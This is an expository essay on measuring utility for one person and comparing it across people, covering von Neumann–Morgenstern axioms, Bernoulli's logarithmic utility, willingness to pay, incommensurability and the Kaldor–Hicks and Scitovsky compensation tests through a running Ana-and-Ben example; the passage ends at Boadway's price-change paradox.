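# Money and utility as common units for decisions, and the problem of comparing one person's utility with another's

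## How utility is measured for one person, and what the number leaves open

Most decisions that affect several people leave some better off and others worse off. To judge such a decision as a whole, a government, court or family has to weigh the gains against the losses, which is easiest when both are measured in the same unit. Economists have mostly used money or utility. In money, a change is measured by how much each person would pay to get it or to stop it. Utility is a number assigned to an outcome, with larger numbers for outcomes a person prefers. But a dollar matters more to some people than to others, and the way decision theorists now construct utility gives each person a separate scale. Philosophers and economists call this second difficulty the problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility.

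Early writers on utility avoided this difficulty because they meant something else by the word. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher behind classical utilitarianism, thought of utility as pleasure, which people could gauge by looking inward. He proposed the faintest distinguishable pleasure as its unit and wanted lawmakers to go by the sum, but nobody found a reliable way to measure pleasure. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" argued that choices are the only secure evidence about utility, and that they reveal an order but no amounts. Lionel Robbins denied that anyone could compare two people's satisfactions by observation. *Expected utility*, by the economist John Quiggin (2002), describes how economists rewrote their theory in terms of preferences in the 1930s and 1940s and seemed to have got rid of utility for good. Utility returned almost at once,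 in 1944, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to recover amounts from choices among gambles. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had worked out the idea in 1926, but it got little notice. The new numbers describe one person's preferences and don't imply that there is a feeling or substance being counted.

### Order without amounts

Suppose Ana and Ben share a house with one spare room, and their landlord offers to fit it out for free in one of four ways. Option A is a music room with a piano, B is a workshop with a small keyboard, C is only a workshop, and D is a music room with only the keyboard. Ana plays, and she ranks the options A, D, B, C from best to worst. Ben does woodwork and cares only about getting the workshop, so he prefers B and C to A and D and is indifferent within each pair.

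An ordinal utility function records only such a ranking. For Ana, it could assign 4 to A, 3 to D, 2 to B and 1 to C. The numbers 100, 3, 2 and 1 would give the same ranking, so the size of the gap between 100 and 3 has no meaning. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson state that, for a finite list of options, such a function exists if and only if the person's preferences are complete and transitive. Complete means that for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Transitive means that if Ana likes B at least as well as C, and D at least as well as B, then she likes D at least as well as C.

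Even these conditions have critics. Completeness is easy to accept for four uses of a spare room, but harder when one option makes two more people literate and the other lets two more people reach the age of sixty. A thoughtful person may have no view about which is better. A well-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose Ana preferred B to A, D to B, and A to D. Starting with A, she would pay a little to swap it for B, again to swap B for D, and again to swap D for A. She would end up with A and less money, even though she wanted to make each swap.

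Ordinal numbers are enough to predict which of two certain outcomes Ana will pick, but not what she will pick when chance is involved. Suppose she can have either D for certain or a coin toss between A and C. With the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1, the toss averages 2.5 and D has 3, so D looks better. With 100, 3, 2 and 1, the toss averages 50.5 and looks far better. Yet both sets of numbers represent the same ranking. Decision theorists recommend choosing the gamble with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability, a rule they call maximising expected utility. If the ordinalists were right that the numbers represent only an order, that rule had no definite meaning.

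### Amounts from lotteries

Ramsey and von Neumann used a person's choices between gambles to measure utility. If Ana's ranking of outcomes that are certain does not settle how she should gamble, then the way she gambles gives information that the ranking lacks. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, explains the method. A "lottery" here is any arrangement that yields one outcome with a known probability and another otherwise.

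The method begins with two arbitrary decisions. Take two options between which Ana is not indifferent, say her worst and her best, and give C the number 0 and A the number 1. Now offer her D for certain against a lottery between A and C, and adjust the chance of A until she no longer minds which she gets. Suppose that this happens when the chance of A is even. The expected utility of the lottery is

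0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5,

and since Ana finds D exactly as good as the lottery, D must have a utility of 0.5 as well. For B the point of balance lies much lower. Ana is indifferent between B and a lottery that has a 10% chance of A and otherwise gives C, so that

u(B) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1.

The keyboard in the workshop evidently means little to her. She would give it up for any chance above one in ten of getting the piano, even though losing would leave the workshop bare.

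Measuring options outside the range from C to A takes only a small change to the choice Ana is offered. Suppose the landlord adds option E, a recording studio, which Ana likes even better than A. She now chooses between A for certain and a lottery between E and C. If she is indifferent when the chance of E is 0.5, then 1 = 0.5 × u(E), and E has a utility of 2. More generally, if she is indifferent when the chance of E is p, then u(E) = 1/p. For an option F that is worse than C, such as a noisy boiler, C becomes the certain outcome and the lottery gives A with probability p and F otherwise. If she is indifferent, then 0 = p + (1 − p) × u(F), so u(F) = −p/(1 − p).

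Numbers obtained this way are a person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and one unit on such a scale is a "util". They are cardinal, meaning that both their order and the gaps between them carry information.

The calculation assumes that Ana ranks lotteries by expected utility, a rule the ordinalists had questioned, so it may look circular. Schwarz replies that the method uses the rule in reverse, to work out a person's utilities from her choices rather than what to choose from her utilities. Measuring any quantity that nobody can observe directly requires some assumption about how it affects things people can observe. But this assumption might not hold for Ana, so von Neumann and Morgenstern asked exactly what her preferences must be like for the method to work.

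### The axioms

Completeness and transitivity are still required, and they now apply to lotteries as well as to outcomes that are certain. Schwarz also lists a condition that only the final chances matter when a lottery's prizes are tickets in further lotteries. For example, a coin toss whose prize is a second coin toss for the piano is worth exactly as much to Ana, before either toss, as a single draw with a one-in-four chance of winning it. Most of the debate has been about the two remaining axioms, continuity and independence.

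Continuity guarantees that a point of balance exists. If Ana prefers A to D and D to C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good for her as D. This rules out any outcome so terrible that a person would refuse every gamble containing it, however small the chance. Many people think they would refuse any gamble that would either kill them or win them ten dollars. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, although a car might hit them. Their reply is good, at least for the modest stakes at which anyone would actually measure utilities.

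Independence requires Ana to ignore whatever two lotteries have in common. If she likes D at least as well as B, then she must like "D with probability p, otherwise X" at least as well as "B with probability p, otherwise X", for any X. Many people violate this requirement in a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953, though it is hard to deny in the abstract. In Steele and Stefánsson's version, one ticket is drawn from a hundred numbered tickets. People first choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on all the others. Many take the certain money. They then face the same choice, except that tickets 35 to 100 now pay nothing under either option. That leaves 34 chances in a hundred of $2,400 against 33 chances in a hundred of $2,500, and many of the same people choose the larger prize.

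No utilities fit both answers. Someone who takes the certain $2,400 must have

0.34 × u($2,400) > 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0),

and someone who goes for the $2,500 in the altered choice must have the same inequality the other way round. People who choose like this can explain themselves perfectly well: risking nothing at all when $2,400 was there for the taking is a different matter from adding a sliver of risk to a gamble that will probably pay nothing anyway. Whether that explanation makes them rational is an old quarrel. For the measurement of utility the upshot is simpler. They have no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, and a group that planned to add up its members' utilities would have no number to enter for them.

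Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences satisfy the axioms, the person ranks all lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. They also proved that this function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

### What a change of scale leaves alone

The 0 and the 1 on Ana's scale were arbitrary. Had C received 20 and A received 100, then D, halfway between them, would have come out at 60, and B, a tenth of the way up, at 28. Each of these numbers comes from the old one by the formula u* = 20 + 80u. The general form is

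u* = a + bu, with b positive,

where a moves the zero and b changes the size of the unit. Mathematicians call this a positive affine transformation. It does no harm to the measurement, because the expected utility of any lottery on the new scale is simply a plus b times its expected utility on the old one, and so all lotteries keep their order.

Utility scales resemble temperature scales, a comparison Schwarz also makes. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit, and twenty degrees Celsius is 68, so the second temperature is twice the first in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit. Ratios of differences stay the same, though, since a rise from 10 to 30 degrees Celsius is twice a rise from 10 to 20 on either scale. Ana's numbers behave in the same way. D has five times the utility of B on her original scale and a little over twice on the new one, so that ratio reflects only the choice of scale.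 But the step from B up to A is nine times the step from C up to B on both scales (0.9 against 0.1, and 72 against 8), and this reflects her preferences, at least as they show in how she gambles. Whether it also measures how much better off she would be is a separate question, and the philosopher John Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, warns that economists have often conflated the two because they use the word "utility" for both.

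Ben's numbers take less work because his four options fall into two groups. One can give 0 to A and D and 1 to B and C. A lottery would add no information, since no option falls between the two groups.

Ana's and Ben's scales both run from 0 to 1, but nothing in how the scales are constructed supports treating her 1 and his 1 as the same amount of something. Steele and Stefánsson imagine two people who rank three holiday destinations in the same order and accept exactly the same lotteries among them. The top destination may be a dream come true for one and merely the best of a poor selection for the other. Even two people who agreed about every possible outcome and lottery, and so always made the same choices, could differ in this way. One might be lukewarm about all of it while the other was torn between ecstasy and misery.

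### Levels and units

"Comparing utilities" can mean two things, and people may be able to do one without the other. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Christian List gives exact definitions of both, writing W for a person's welfare. A level comparison is a claim that one person is at least as well off in one situation as another person is in some situation:

W_i(x) ≥ W_j(y).

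"Ana with a bare workshop is at least as well off as Ben with a piano in the house" is a level comparison. A unit comparison is a claim about how large one person's gain is relative to another person's gain or loss:

[W_i(x₁) − W_i(y₁)] / [W_j(x₂) − W_j(y₂)] = λ,

where λ is some number. "Ana would gain twice as much from the piano as Ben would gain from the workshop" is a claim of this kind.

Ana might be healthy and have many friends while Ben is ill and lonely. She would then be better off than Ben whatever the landlord did with the room, but either of them could still have more at stake in the decision. Someone could also be confident that the piano means more to Ana than the workshop means to Ben without knowing which of them has the better life.

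List, building on work by the economist Amartya Sen, distinguishes unit comparisons from level comparisons by which changes of scale leave each one meaningful. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities allow each person's scale to shift and stretch independently, with its own a and b, so no comparison between people is meaningful. If everyone's scale must stretch by the same factor b but the zeros can still move separately, unit comparisons become meaningful and level comparisons do not. For example, adding 50 to all of Ana's numbers would put her above Ben everywhere without changing the size of any gain or loss. Level comparisons are meaningful under a different restriction, where the numbers may change in any way that keeps their order, even if it stretches them unevenly, provided that the same change applies to everybody. This preserves who is above whom but not the sizes of the gaps. Both kinds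 of comparison hold only when everyone shares the same a and the same b.

Whether a group needs to compare people's utility levels or their units depends on its rule for deciding. It must compare levels if the rule favours whoever is worst off. If the rule adds utilities, the group needs only a common unit, because moving a person's zero changes the total by the same amount for every option.

### The exchange rate between Ana and Ben

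Suppose Ana and Ben agree to take the option with the largest sum of utilities. To add their utilities, they need an exchange rate, r, the number of Ben's utils that they count as equal to one of Ana's. At the outset, they know only that r is greater than zero, assuming Ana counts for something. The total for each option, in Ben's utils, is as follows.

| Option | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Total in Ben's utils |
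|---|---|---|---|
| A: music room with piano | 1 | 0 | r |
| B: workshop with keyboard | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1r + 1 |
| C: workshop only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D: music room with keyboard | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5r |

Two of the options drop out whatever r may be. B always beats C, by 0.1r, and A always beats D, by 0.5r. Between A and B the exchange rate decides. A has the larger total when

r > 0.1r + 1, that is, when 0.9r > 1, or r > 10/9.

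If they choose the piano over the workshop with the keyboard, Ana gains 0.9 of her utils and Ben loses one of his. They should therefore get the piano if one of Ana's utils is worth more than 10/9 (about 1.11) of Ben's, and the workshop with the keyboard if it is worth less. At exactly 10/9, the two options tie.

Adding the numbers as they stand in the table gives 1 for A and 1.1 for B, which favours the workshop, but it also sets r at 1. The only reason for that value is that whoever measured Ana's preferences happened to write 1 beside the piano. Had they written 2, all of Ana's numbers would have doubled, and the totals would have been 2 for A and 1.2 for B, favouring the piano even though neither person's preferences had changed. The threshold for r would also have fallen from 10/9 to 5/9, so an exchange rate has meaning only for a particular pair of scales. Anyone who wants to add the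 two utilities on the table's scales has to supply a value for r and defend it. Asking Ana and Ben more questions about which lotteries they would accept for themselves cannot show whether r is above or below 10/9.

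## Why money is a poor guide even to one person's choices

Money seems to provide the common unit that Ana's and Ben's utilities lack. Each of them could put a price on the landlord's four options, and her dollars buy exactly what his do. But before adding their prices together, we should first check how well money measures what matters to one person. The simplest rule for a single person is to choose the option with the highest expected money value.

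### Bernoulli's argument

Suppose Ana has $10,000 in all, and somebody offers her a coin toss. On heads she gains $10,000, and on tails she loses $6,000. Her expected gain is

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $6,000 = $2,000,

so by the money rule she should accept. Yet tails would leave her with $4,000, and plenty of sensible people in her position would refuse.

Daniel Bernoulli (1954), in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, first published in Latin in 1738, imagined a very poor man who comes by a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket's expected value is 10,000 ducats, but Bernoulli thought the man could reasonably sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be wrong to refuse it at that price. If both judgements are right, no rule based only on the sums and their probabilities can suit everybody. The same sum benefits one owner more than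 another, and Bernoulli called this benefit the sum's utility.

He then proposed a formula. The utility of a small gain, he supposed, is inversely proportional to what the person already has, so that a gain of dx to someone with wealth x adds

du = b × dx/x,

where b is a constant. Adding up these small steps gives a logarithm, u = b log x, plus a constant that makes no difference to choices. Every doubling of wealth then adds the same amount of utility, whether from $10,000 to $20,000 or from $20,000 to $40,000. For Ana's coin toss (taking b as 1) the expected utility is

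0.5 × log 20,000 + 0.5 × log 4,000 = log √(20,000 × 4,000) ≈ log 8,944.

The toss is therefore as good for Ana as having $8,944 for certain. She has $10,000 now, so she should refuse, and if she were already committed to the toss, she should pay up to $1,056 to get out of it. She should accept if her wealth W is above $15,000, because (W + 10,000)(W − 6,000) is then greater than W².

The same reasoning explains why insurance exists. Bernoulli's example is a merchant in St Petersburg who awaits a cargo worth 10,000 rubles, on a route where five ships in a hundred sink. Insurance costs 800 rubles and the expected loss is only 500, so by the money rule he should never buy it. By the logarithmic formula, he should insure if the rest of his fortune is below about 5,043 rubles, and anyone with more than about 14,243 rubles should be willing to sell him the policy, because the trade raises the expected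 utility of both.

Bernoulli's paper grew out of a puzzle that his cousin Nicolas posed. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if that happens on the first toss, two if on the second, four if on the third, doubling with each further toss. Each possible length of the game adds half a ducat to Paul's expected winnings, and there is no limit to the length, so the expected value is infinite. Nicolas thought any reasonable man would gladly sell his place in the game for twenty ducats. Under Bernoulli's formula, the game is worth about three ducats to someone who owns ten and about six to someone who owns a thousand.

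None of this shows that the logarithm is the right curve. Bernoulli admitted exceptions, such as a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs another 2,000 to buy his freedom, and who may value that gain more than a poorer man would. The Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer, in a letter of 1728 that Bernoulli quotes, had suggested the square root instead. If we apply Cramer's curve to Ana's total wealth, the toss is worth as much to her as having about 10,472 for certain, so she should accept after all. Both curves flatten as wealth grows, which is enough to show that the money rule fails, but they lead to opposite decisions about this gamble. Anyone advising Ana has to find out which curve fits her preferences, for instance by offering her lotteries with money prizes.

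### Money in arguments about rationality

Bernoulli noted that the money rule is still roughly right when the sums are small compared with a person's wealth. If the coin toss shrinks a hundredfold, so that Ana could win $100 or lose $60, its expected money value is $20 and its value to her on the logarithmic curve is $19.68. Philosophers have relied on this near-agreement whenever they have used bets to argue about what is rational to believe or prefer.

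The best known of these arguments is the Dutch book, which goes back to Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow. De Finetti identified a person's degree of belief in rain with the price, as a fraction of the prize, at which she would either buy or sell the ticket. If Ana's price is 60 cents for this ticket and also 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry, someone can sell her both for $1.20, and she will lose 20 cents whatever the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that any set of prices that breaks the laws of probability allows bets that guarantee one side a loss. Ramsey and de Finetti both regarded the loss as revealing a kind of inconsistency in Ana's beliefs, which she would have even if nobody ever offered her a bet.

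For prices to reveal beliefs in this way, a dollar has to be worth the same to her whether she wins or loses. With large stakes it isn't. Let Ana have $10,000 and the logarithmic curve, and let her be certain that a coin is fair. For a ticket that pays $10,000 on heads, she would give at most about $3,820, since

(20,000 − 3,820) × (10,000 − 3,820) ≈ 10,000².

She would pay the same for a ticket on tails. Anyone who inferred her beliefs from these two prices would conclude that she gives heads and tails a 38% chance each, although her actual beliefs are coherent. For a ticket that pays $10, her price is about a tenth of a cent below $5, so the distortion almost disappears.

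Small stakes do not cure every distortion, however. Suppose Ana gives herself an even chance of losing her job, and would have $5,000 if she lost it and $10,000 if she kept it. On the logarithmic curve a dollar does twice as much for her in the bad case. The price q that she would pay for a ticket worth $1 if she loses the job then satisfies

q × (0.5/5,000 + 0.5/10,000) = 0.5/5,000,

so q is two thirds, however little money is involved. She pays 67 cents on the dollar for something she thinks as likely as not, because the money would arrive when she needed it. Betting arguments therefore have to assume that the events she bets on don't change what money is worth to her, as well as that the stakes are small. Ramsey avoided the difficulty by measuring a person's utilities first and then stating the bets in those.

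The money-pump argument, which the previous section described as a defence of transitivity, does not depend on money. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) replaces the payment with a "souring", an outcome just like the original except that it is worse in some respect the person cares about, such as the same piano with a scratch. The argument needs only the assumption that anyone who prefers one thing to another would make some small enough sacrifice to get it. Without that assumption, Ana could prefer each swap in the cycle but refuse to pay even a cent for it, so she could keep swapping forever without losing anything.

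What Ana knows about the offers also matters. If she prefers B to A, D to B and A to D, and sees all three offers coming, she can stop after the swap to B. In Gustafsson's version, the exploiter therefore starts by asking her to pay to keep A. If she refuses, she will get a chance to take D, and if she passes that up, a chance to swap A for B. She can work out that she would take B at the last step, so at the step before it she would take D, which she prefers to B. Refusing to pay would leave her with D. She prefers A to D by some margin, so she pays.

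### What Ana would pay and what she would ask

Prices for goods raise the same difficulty as prices for gambles. Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up to get one outcome instead of another, and it depends on how much money she has. Suppose the landlord now charges for the piano, and that having it instead of the keyboard is as good for Ana as a 10% increase in her wealth, however rich she is. With $10,000, she would pay up to $909 for it, since the remaining $9,091 plus 10% is about $10,000. With $100,000, she would pay up to $9,091 because each dollar matters less to her, even though she likes music no more than she would with $10,000.

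Economists also measure the least Ana would take to give up the piano if she already had the right to it, which they call her "willingness to accept." When she has $10,000, this is $1,000, a little more than the $909 she would pay, because she starts from a better position when the piano is already hers. Bernoulli had already noted that the amount a buyer should pay for a place in Peter's game differs somewhat from what the place would be worth to him once he owned it, though the difference is tiny for anyone with a large fortune.

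Experiments have found gaps between selling and buying prices that are far too big for Bernoulli's curve to explain. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990), Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave coffee mugs that cost $6 in the campus shop to half of a class of 44 students at Cornell University. The owners named the lowest price at which they would sell, the others named the highest at which they would buy, and real trades followed. Because the mugs were given out at random, about half of the 22 should have changed hands, but no more than four did in any of the four rounds. The median owner wanted $5.25, and the median buyer offered between $2.25 and $2.75. For a student with $1,000, Bernoulli's curve would put the gap at under three cents.

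The three economists concluded that people feel losing a thing more keenly than gaining it. That may not be the full explanation, since Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler reported in 2005 that the gap between owners' and buyers' prices for mugs disappeared when they trained people thoroughly in the pricing procedure and let them practise. Still, anyone measuring a mug's worth to a student in money has to decide whether to ask her as a buyer or as an owner, and in the Cornell classroom owners gave roughly double the price that buyers did.

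### Goods that people refuse to price

Someone who knew Ana's wealth and the shape of her utility curve might be able to correct the distortions described so far, but some philosophers doubt that money can always measure what a person values, even with such corrections. Suppose a stranger offers Ana money never to speak to Ben again. She may refuse any sum and take offence at the offer. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), held that such refusals are part of what friendship is, and that people who would put a price on a friend are incapable of friendship. He also observed that someone who would be indignant at an offer of money to leave a spouse for a month may accept a well-paid job that separates them for just as long. Elizabeth Anderson, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), argued that the problem arises because different goods call for different attitudes. We use merchandise,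 but we owe friends affection and loyalty, so pricing a friend means treating the friend as merchandise.

In her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays on the subject, Ruth Chang distinguishes two ideas that are easily confused. In her usage, things are "incommensurable" if no common unit measures them precisely, and "incomparable" if nobody can truly say how they compare at all. Things without a common unit can still be comparable, since one act can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units. Chang adds that every comparison is made in some respect, which she calls a covering value. For example, cheese is a better housewarming present than chalk, though the two can't be compared in the abstract.

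On this view, Ana's refusal to trade does not show that friendship and money are incomparable. She may refuse because the friendship is better than any sum the stranger could name, which is itself a comparison. Raz's traveller with the well-paid job makes that answer seem too simple, because the example shows that money can sometimes outweigh time together. But taking a job is a different act from taking a bribe. Spending a month apart because a stranger paid for it may change a marriage in a way that a month apart for work does not. If the outcomes include what Ana would have done to get the money, she can rank them in the usual way and still find the stranger's offer disgusting.

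A better argument for incomparability starts from choices that offend nobody. *Incommensurable Values*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses Raz's example of a person who could have an equally successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, where neither career seems better. If the two were exactly equal in value, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but a small rise in a lawyer's salary doesn't seem enough to make it better. So the careers seem not to be equal either. Philosophers disagree about how to explain this. John Broome thinks "better than" is vague in such cases. Donald Regan thinks that one career is better or they are equal, and that we can't tell which. Chang adds a fourth relation, "on a par", for things that are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal. Unless Regan is right, no price for the clarinettist's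 career in units of lawyer's pay can be correct, because any price would imply that the careers are equal or that one is better.

Herlitz (2025), in *Effectiveness analysis and value incommensurability*, applies the argument to health care. Unless saving a life outranks any number of cured headaches, there must be some number of cured headaches that is neither better nor worse than saving one life. If adding one dollar to those cured headaches would not make them better than saving the life, the two were not equal in value. Planners nonetheless rank such benefits by quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which count each year of life at a fraction between 0 and 1 according to the person's health. Herlitz describes a technology P that adds ten years of life and improves quality by 0.2 for eight years, and a technology Q that adds eight years and improves quality by 0.5 for eight years. P scores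 10 + 1.6 = 11.6 and Q scores 8 + 4 = 12, so Q ranks higher. If longer life and better quality of life are incommensurable, that ranking is an artefact of adding them, and better surveys of patients would not remove it.

The psychologists Walasek and Brown (2023) go furthest in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, denying that people have any universal scale of value even for everyday choices. They imagine a university choosing between a candidate with a strong citation record and teaching ratings of 4 out of 10, and another with fewer citations and ratings of 7. They argue that there is no underlying quantity of "academic quality" into which citations and ratings can both be converted, so the university must either decide on one criterion alone or count the criteria on which each candidate is better.

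Part of Walasek and Brown's evidence is that the amount people will pay to avoid pain depends heavily on how much money they have available. This is weak support for their conclusion, because Ana's price for the piano rose tenfold with her wealth even though her utility function stayed the same. Preference reversals, where someone favours one candidate in one setting and the other in another, are stronger evidence. But Walasek and Brown themselves expect that even these might disappear if experimenters told people which consideration to base their choice on.

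### Utility as an index, and what it needs

Decision theorists answer that utility numbers only record preferences, so friendship, money and pianos don't need to have anything in common. If the university's committee consistently ranks every pair of candidates, it has a utility function, even if research and teaching have nothing in common. If Ana refuses to give up Ben's friendship for any sum, keeping the friendship gets a higher number than any outcome in which she takes the money.

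This correctly answers the charge that utility theory reduces all goods to one substance. But it relies on the completeness axiom, and the example of the two careers casts doubt on that axiom, because being unable to rank two careers is different from being indifferent between them. Gustafsson distinguishes the two by using sourings, which make one option slightly worse. If Ana were indifferent, cutting the musician's pay by $100 would make her prefer the law, but it need not if she has what he calls a preferential gap. The continuity axiom is also in doubt if Ana would not accept even the smallest extra risk to the friendship for any gain.

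A person with such a gap can lose money. Suppose Ana has an offer of a musician's job, swaps it for a lawyer's, and then swaps that for the musician's job at $100 less. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up with a plainly worse offer than she started with. Nothing forces her to make the second swap, so a swindler could not count on it. Gustafsson still thinks the possibility counts against her preferences, because a series of choices can be irrational only if some choice or attitude within it is. Ana might answer that she will remember what she has turned down and never settle for a worse version of it. Gustafsson rules out this policy by assuming that only the options still open to her should matter. It is hard to see what is irrational about the policy, since it only requires Ana to remember her past options.

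An organisation may find it harder than a person does to remember past choices. Herlitz describes two officials who choose separately. One chooses between treatments x and y, the other between y and x+, which is the same as x but $10 cheaper. Neither version of x is comparable with y, so the first official can justifiably pick x and the second y. Had they picked the other way round, their patients would have had the same two treatments for $10 less. If this happens a thousand times, the organisation spends an extra $10,000 without anybody making an unjustified choice. Planners could prevent this by adopting a complete ranking that respects all the clear comparisons. But many such rankings exist and they conflict, so choosing one is arbitrary. Herlitz finds neither the loss nor an arbitrary ranking appealing. The arbitrary ranking seems the lesser evil when money is tight, provided nobody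 mistakes it for a measurement.

Theorists who give up completeness can still use numbers. They assign Ana a set of utility functions and count her as preferring one option to another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. Her willingness to pay then need not be a single sum. The piano might be worth $700 to her on some of the functions and as much as $1,200 on others. She would clearly pay $600 and refuse to pay $1,300, but at prices in between, her preferences would not determine whether she should buy it, so there would be no single figure for Ana to add to Ben's.

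## What goes wrong when money values are added across people

Even if Ana and Ben can each name a single price, adding their prices creates further problems. Suppose they are choosing between option A, the music room with the piano, and option B, the workshop with the small keyboard. Ana has an income of $120,000 and would pay up to $900 to have A instead of B. Ben has an income of $30,000 and would pay up to $300 to have B instead of A. A rule that adds up dollars therefore favours A by $600.

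Governments use the same rule, called cost-benefit analysis, to judge roads, safety regulations and pollution limits. Adler observed in *Incommensurability and cost-benefit analysis* that American agencies had come to rely on it since President Reagan ordered them in 1981 to weigh the costs and benefits of new regulations. But most of the philosophers, lawyers and economists who had examined whether it had a moral basis thought it did not.

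### Two ways to price a change

Suppose the landlord will build B unless Ana and Ben ask for A, so A is the change they are considering. Economists can price this change in two ways. A person's compensating variation is the amount of money she could give up after the change and be exactly as well off as before. For Ana, this is the $900 she would pay. For Ben it is negative, because he would need to be paid to be as well off with A as with B.

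A person's equivalent variation is the amount of money that would leave her as well off as the change would, if she received it instead. Ben's is minus $300, because losing the workshop is as bad for him as keeping it and losing $300.

If each option is worth a fixed share of income to each of them, as the piano was to Ana in the previous section, Ben would need $303 to accept A, slightly more than he would pay to stop it. Ana would need $907 to give A up. What each would pay is close to what each would accept because the sums are small compared with their incomes. Real people's buying and selling prices can differ much more, as the experiments with coffee mugs showed, and then which option has the larger total may depend on which price is used.

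### Compensation that nobody has to pay

Some economists who accepted Robbins's argument concluded that they could recommend only changes that hurt nobody. Nearly every policy hurts somebody, so this rule left them little advice to give. Pivato (2009) notes in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that it leaves every other choice to politics.

In 1939, the economist Nicholas Kaldor proposed a compensation test, which counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain. Moving from B to A passes, because Ana could pay Ben anything between $303 and $900 and both would be better off than with B. John Hicks offered a variant that counts a change as an improvement if the losers could not profitably bribe the winners to give it up. Ben would pay at most $300 to keep B, and Ana would want $907 to give up A, so A passes this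 test as well.

Neither test seems to require anyone to compare Ana's utility with Ben's. Ana compares her own situations with and without the piano and the payment, and Ben does the same for his. If Ana hands over $600, the case for A is very strong, because both of them prefer A with the payment to B. But that case relies only on the Pareto condition, the rule that if everyone prefers one option to another, so should the group. The compensation test adds something only when Ana keeps her money, and then Ben loses his workshop without being paid.

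Adler compares the test to justifying an action by saying that someone would have consented if asked. A promise binds people because they made it, and a payment that Ana could make but doesn't has no similar force. He also describes a project that passes the test even though it does more harm than good. A machine releases particles that give sunsets a reddish tinge. Rich people enjoy the view from a distance and would pay large sums for it, while poor people living nearby have trouble breathing and would accept moderate sums in compensation. The suffering outweighs the slight pleasure, but the machine passes because the rich can offer more dollars.

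### Two states that each pass against the other

In 1941, Tibor Scitovsky found that Kaldor's test can also contradict itself. Suppose Ana and Ben both have the utility function √apples + √pears. In state X, Ana has two apples and Ben has one pear. In state Y, Ana has one apple and Ben has two pears. The table gives their utilities in each state, with and without a small gift.

| State | Ana | Ben |
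|---|---|---|
| X | 2 apples: 1.41 | 1 pear: 1 |
| X, after Ana gives half an apple | 1½ apples: 1.22 | ½ apple and 1 pear: 1.71 |
| Y | 1 apple: 1 | 2 pears: 1.41 |
| Y, after Ben gives half a pear | 1 apple and ½ pear: 1.71 | 1½ pears: 1.22 |

Moving from X to Y hurts Ana and helps Ben. If Ben gave her half a pear, both would be better off than in X, so the move passes Kaldor's test. But moving back from Y to X passes too. Ben is now the loser, and if Ana gave him half an apple, both would be better off than in Y. A government that followed the test could move back and forth between X and Y forever and count every move as an improvement.

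The contradiction arises because the test compares one state as it stands with the best that people could make of the other by sharing its goods differently. In this example, Ana and Ben would gain from trading in either state, and letting them trade first removes the contradiction. But it can still arise after trading if their tastes differ. Suppose that Ana's utility is 2 × apples + pears and Ben's is apples + 2 × pears. In X, Ana has half an apple and Ben has one and a half apples and the pear, so their utilities are 1 and 3.5. In Y, Ana has the apple and one and a half pears and Ben has half a pear, so their utilities are 3.5 and 1. No trade within either state would help both. Yet if Ana took all the apples and Ben all the pears, their utilities in Y would be 2 and 4, which is better for both than X as it stands, and their utilities in X would be 4 and 2, which is better for both than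 Y as it stands.

Scitovsky proposed calling a change an improvement only if it passes Kaldor's test and the reverse change fails it. This prevents two states from each counting as an improvement on the other, but it does not rank X and Y. The economist Terence Gorman showed in 1955 that the rule can still produce a cycle when there are more than two states.

### A surplus that disappears when someone tries to spend it

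Analysts usually add up compensating variations and take a positive total as proof that some transfer would leave everyone better off, without looking for the transfer itself. In 1974, Robin Boadway showed that this inference can fail when a change alters prices.

Suppose Ana always spends three quarters of her money on apples and the rest on pears, and Ben does the opposite. Together they have 100 apples and 100 pears, which they trade in a market. At first each has $100 and both fruits cost $1. The government then shifts purchasing power to Ana. Because she favours apples, their price rises to $1.40 while pears stay at $1. Once the market settles, Ana has $160 and Ben has $80.

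For people with these tastes, the income needed to stay as well off as before rises with the price of apples, raised to the power of the share they spend on them. Ana now needs

$100 × 1.4^0.75 ≈ $128.70,

so she could give up $31.30 and still be as well off as she was at the start. Ben needs $100 × 1.4^0.25 ≈ $108.78 but has only $80, so he is short by $28.78. The compensating variations add up to a gain of $2.52.

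But the number of apples and pears hasn't changed, and the market had already divided them so that neither person could gain without the other losing. So no transfer of fruit could now make both better off than at the start. If Ana tried to pay Ben, she would buy fewer apples, their price would fall, and the $2.52 would disappear. Reversing the policy also produces an apparent gain, of about $2.14.

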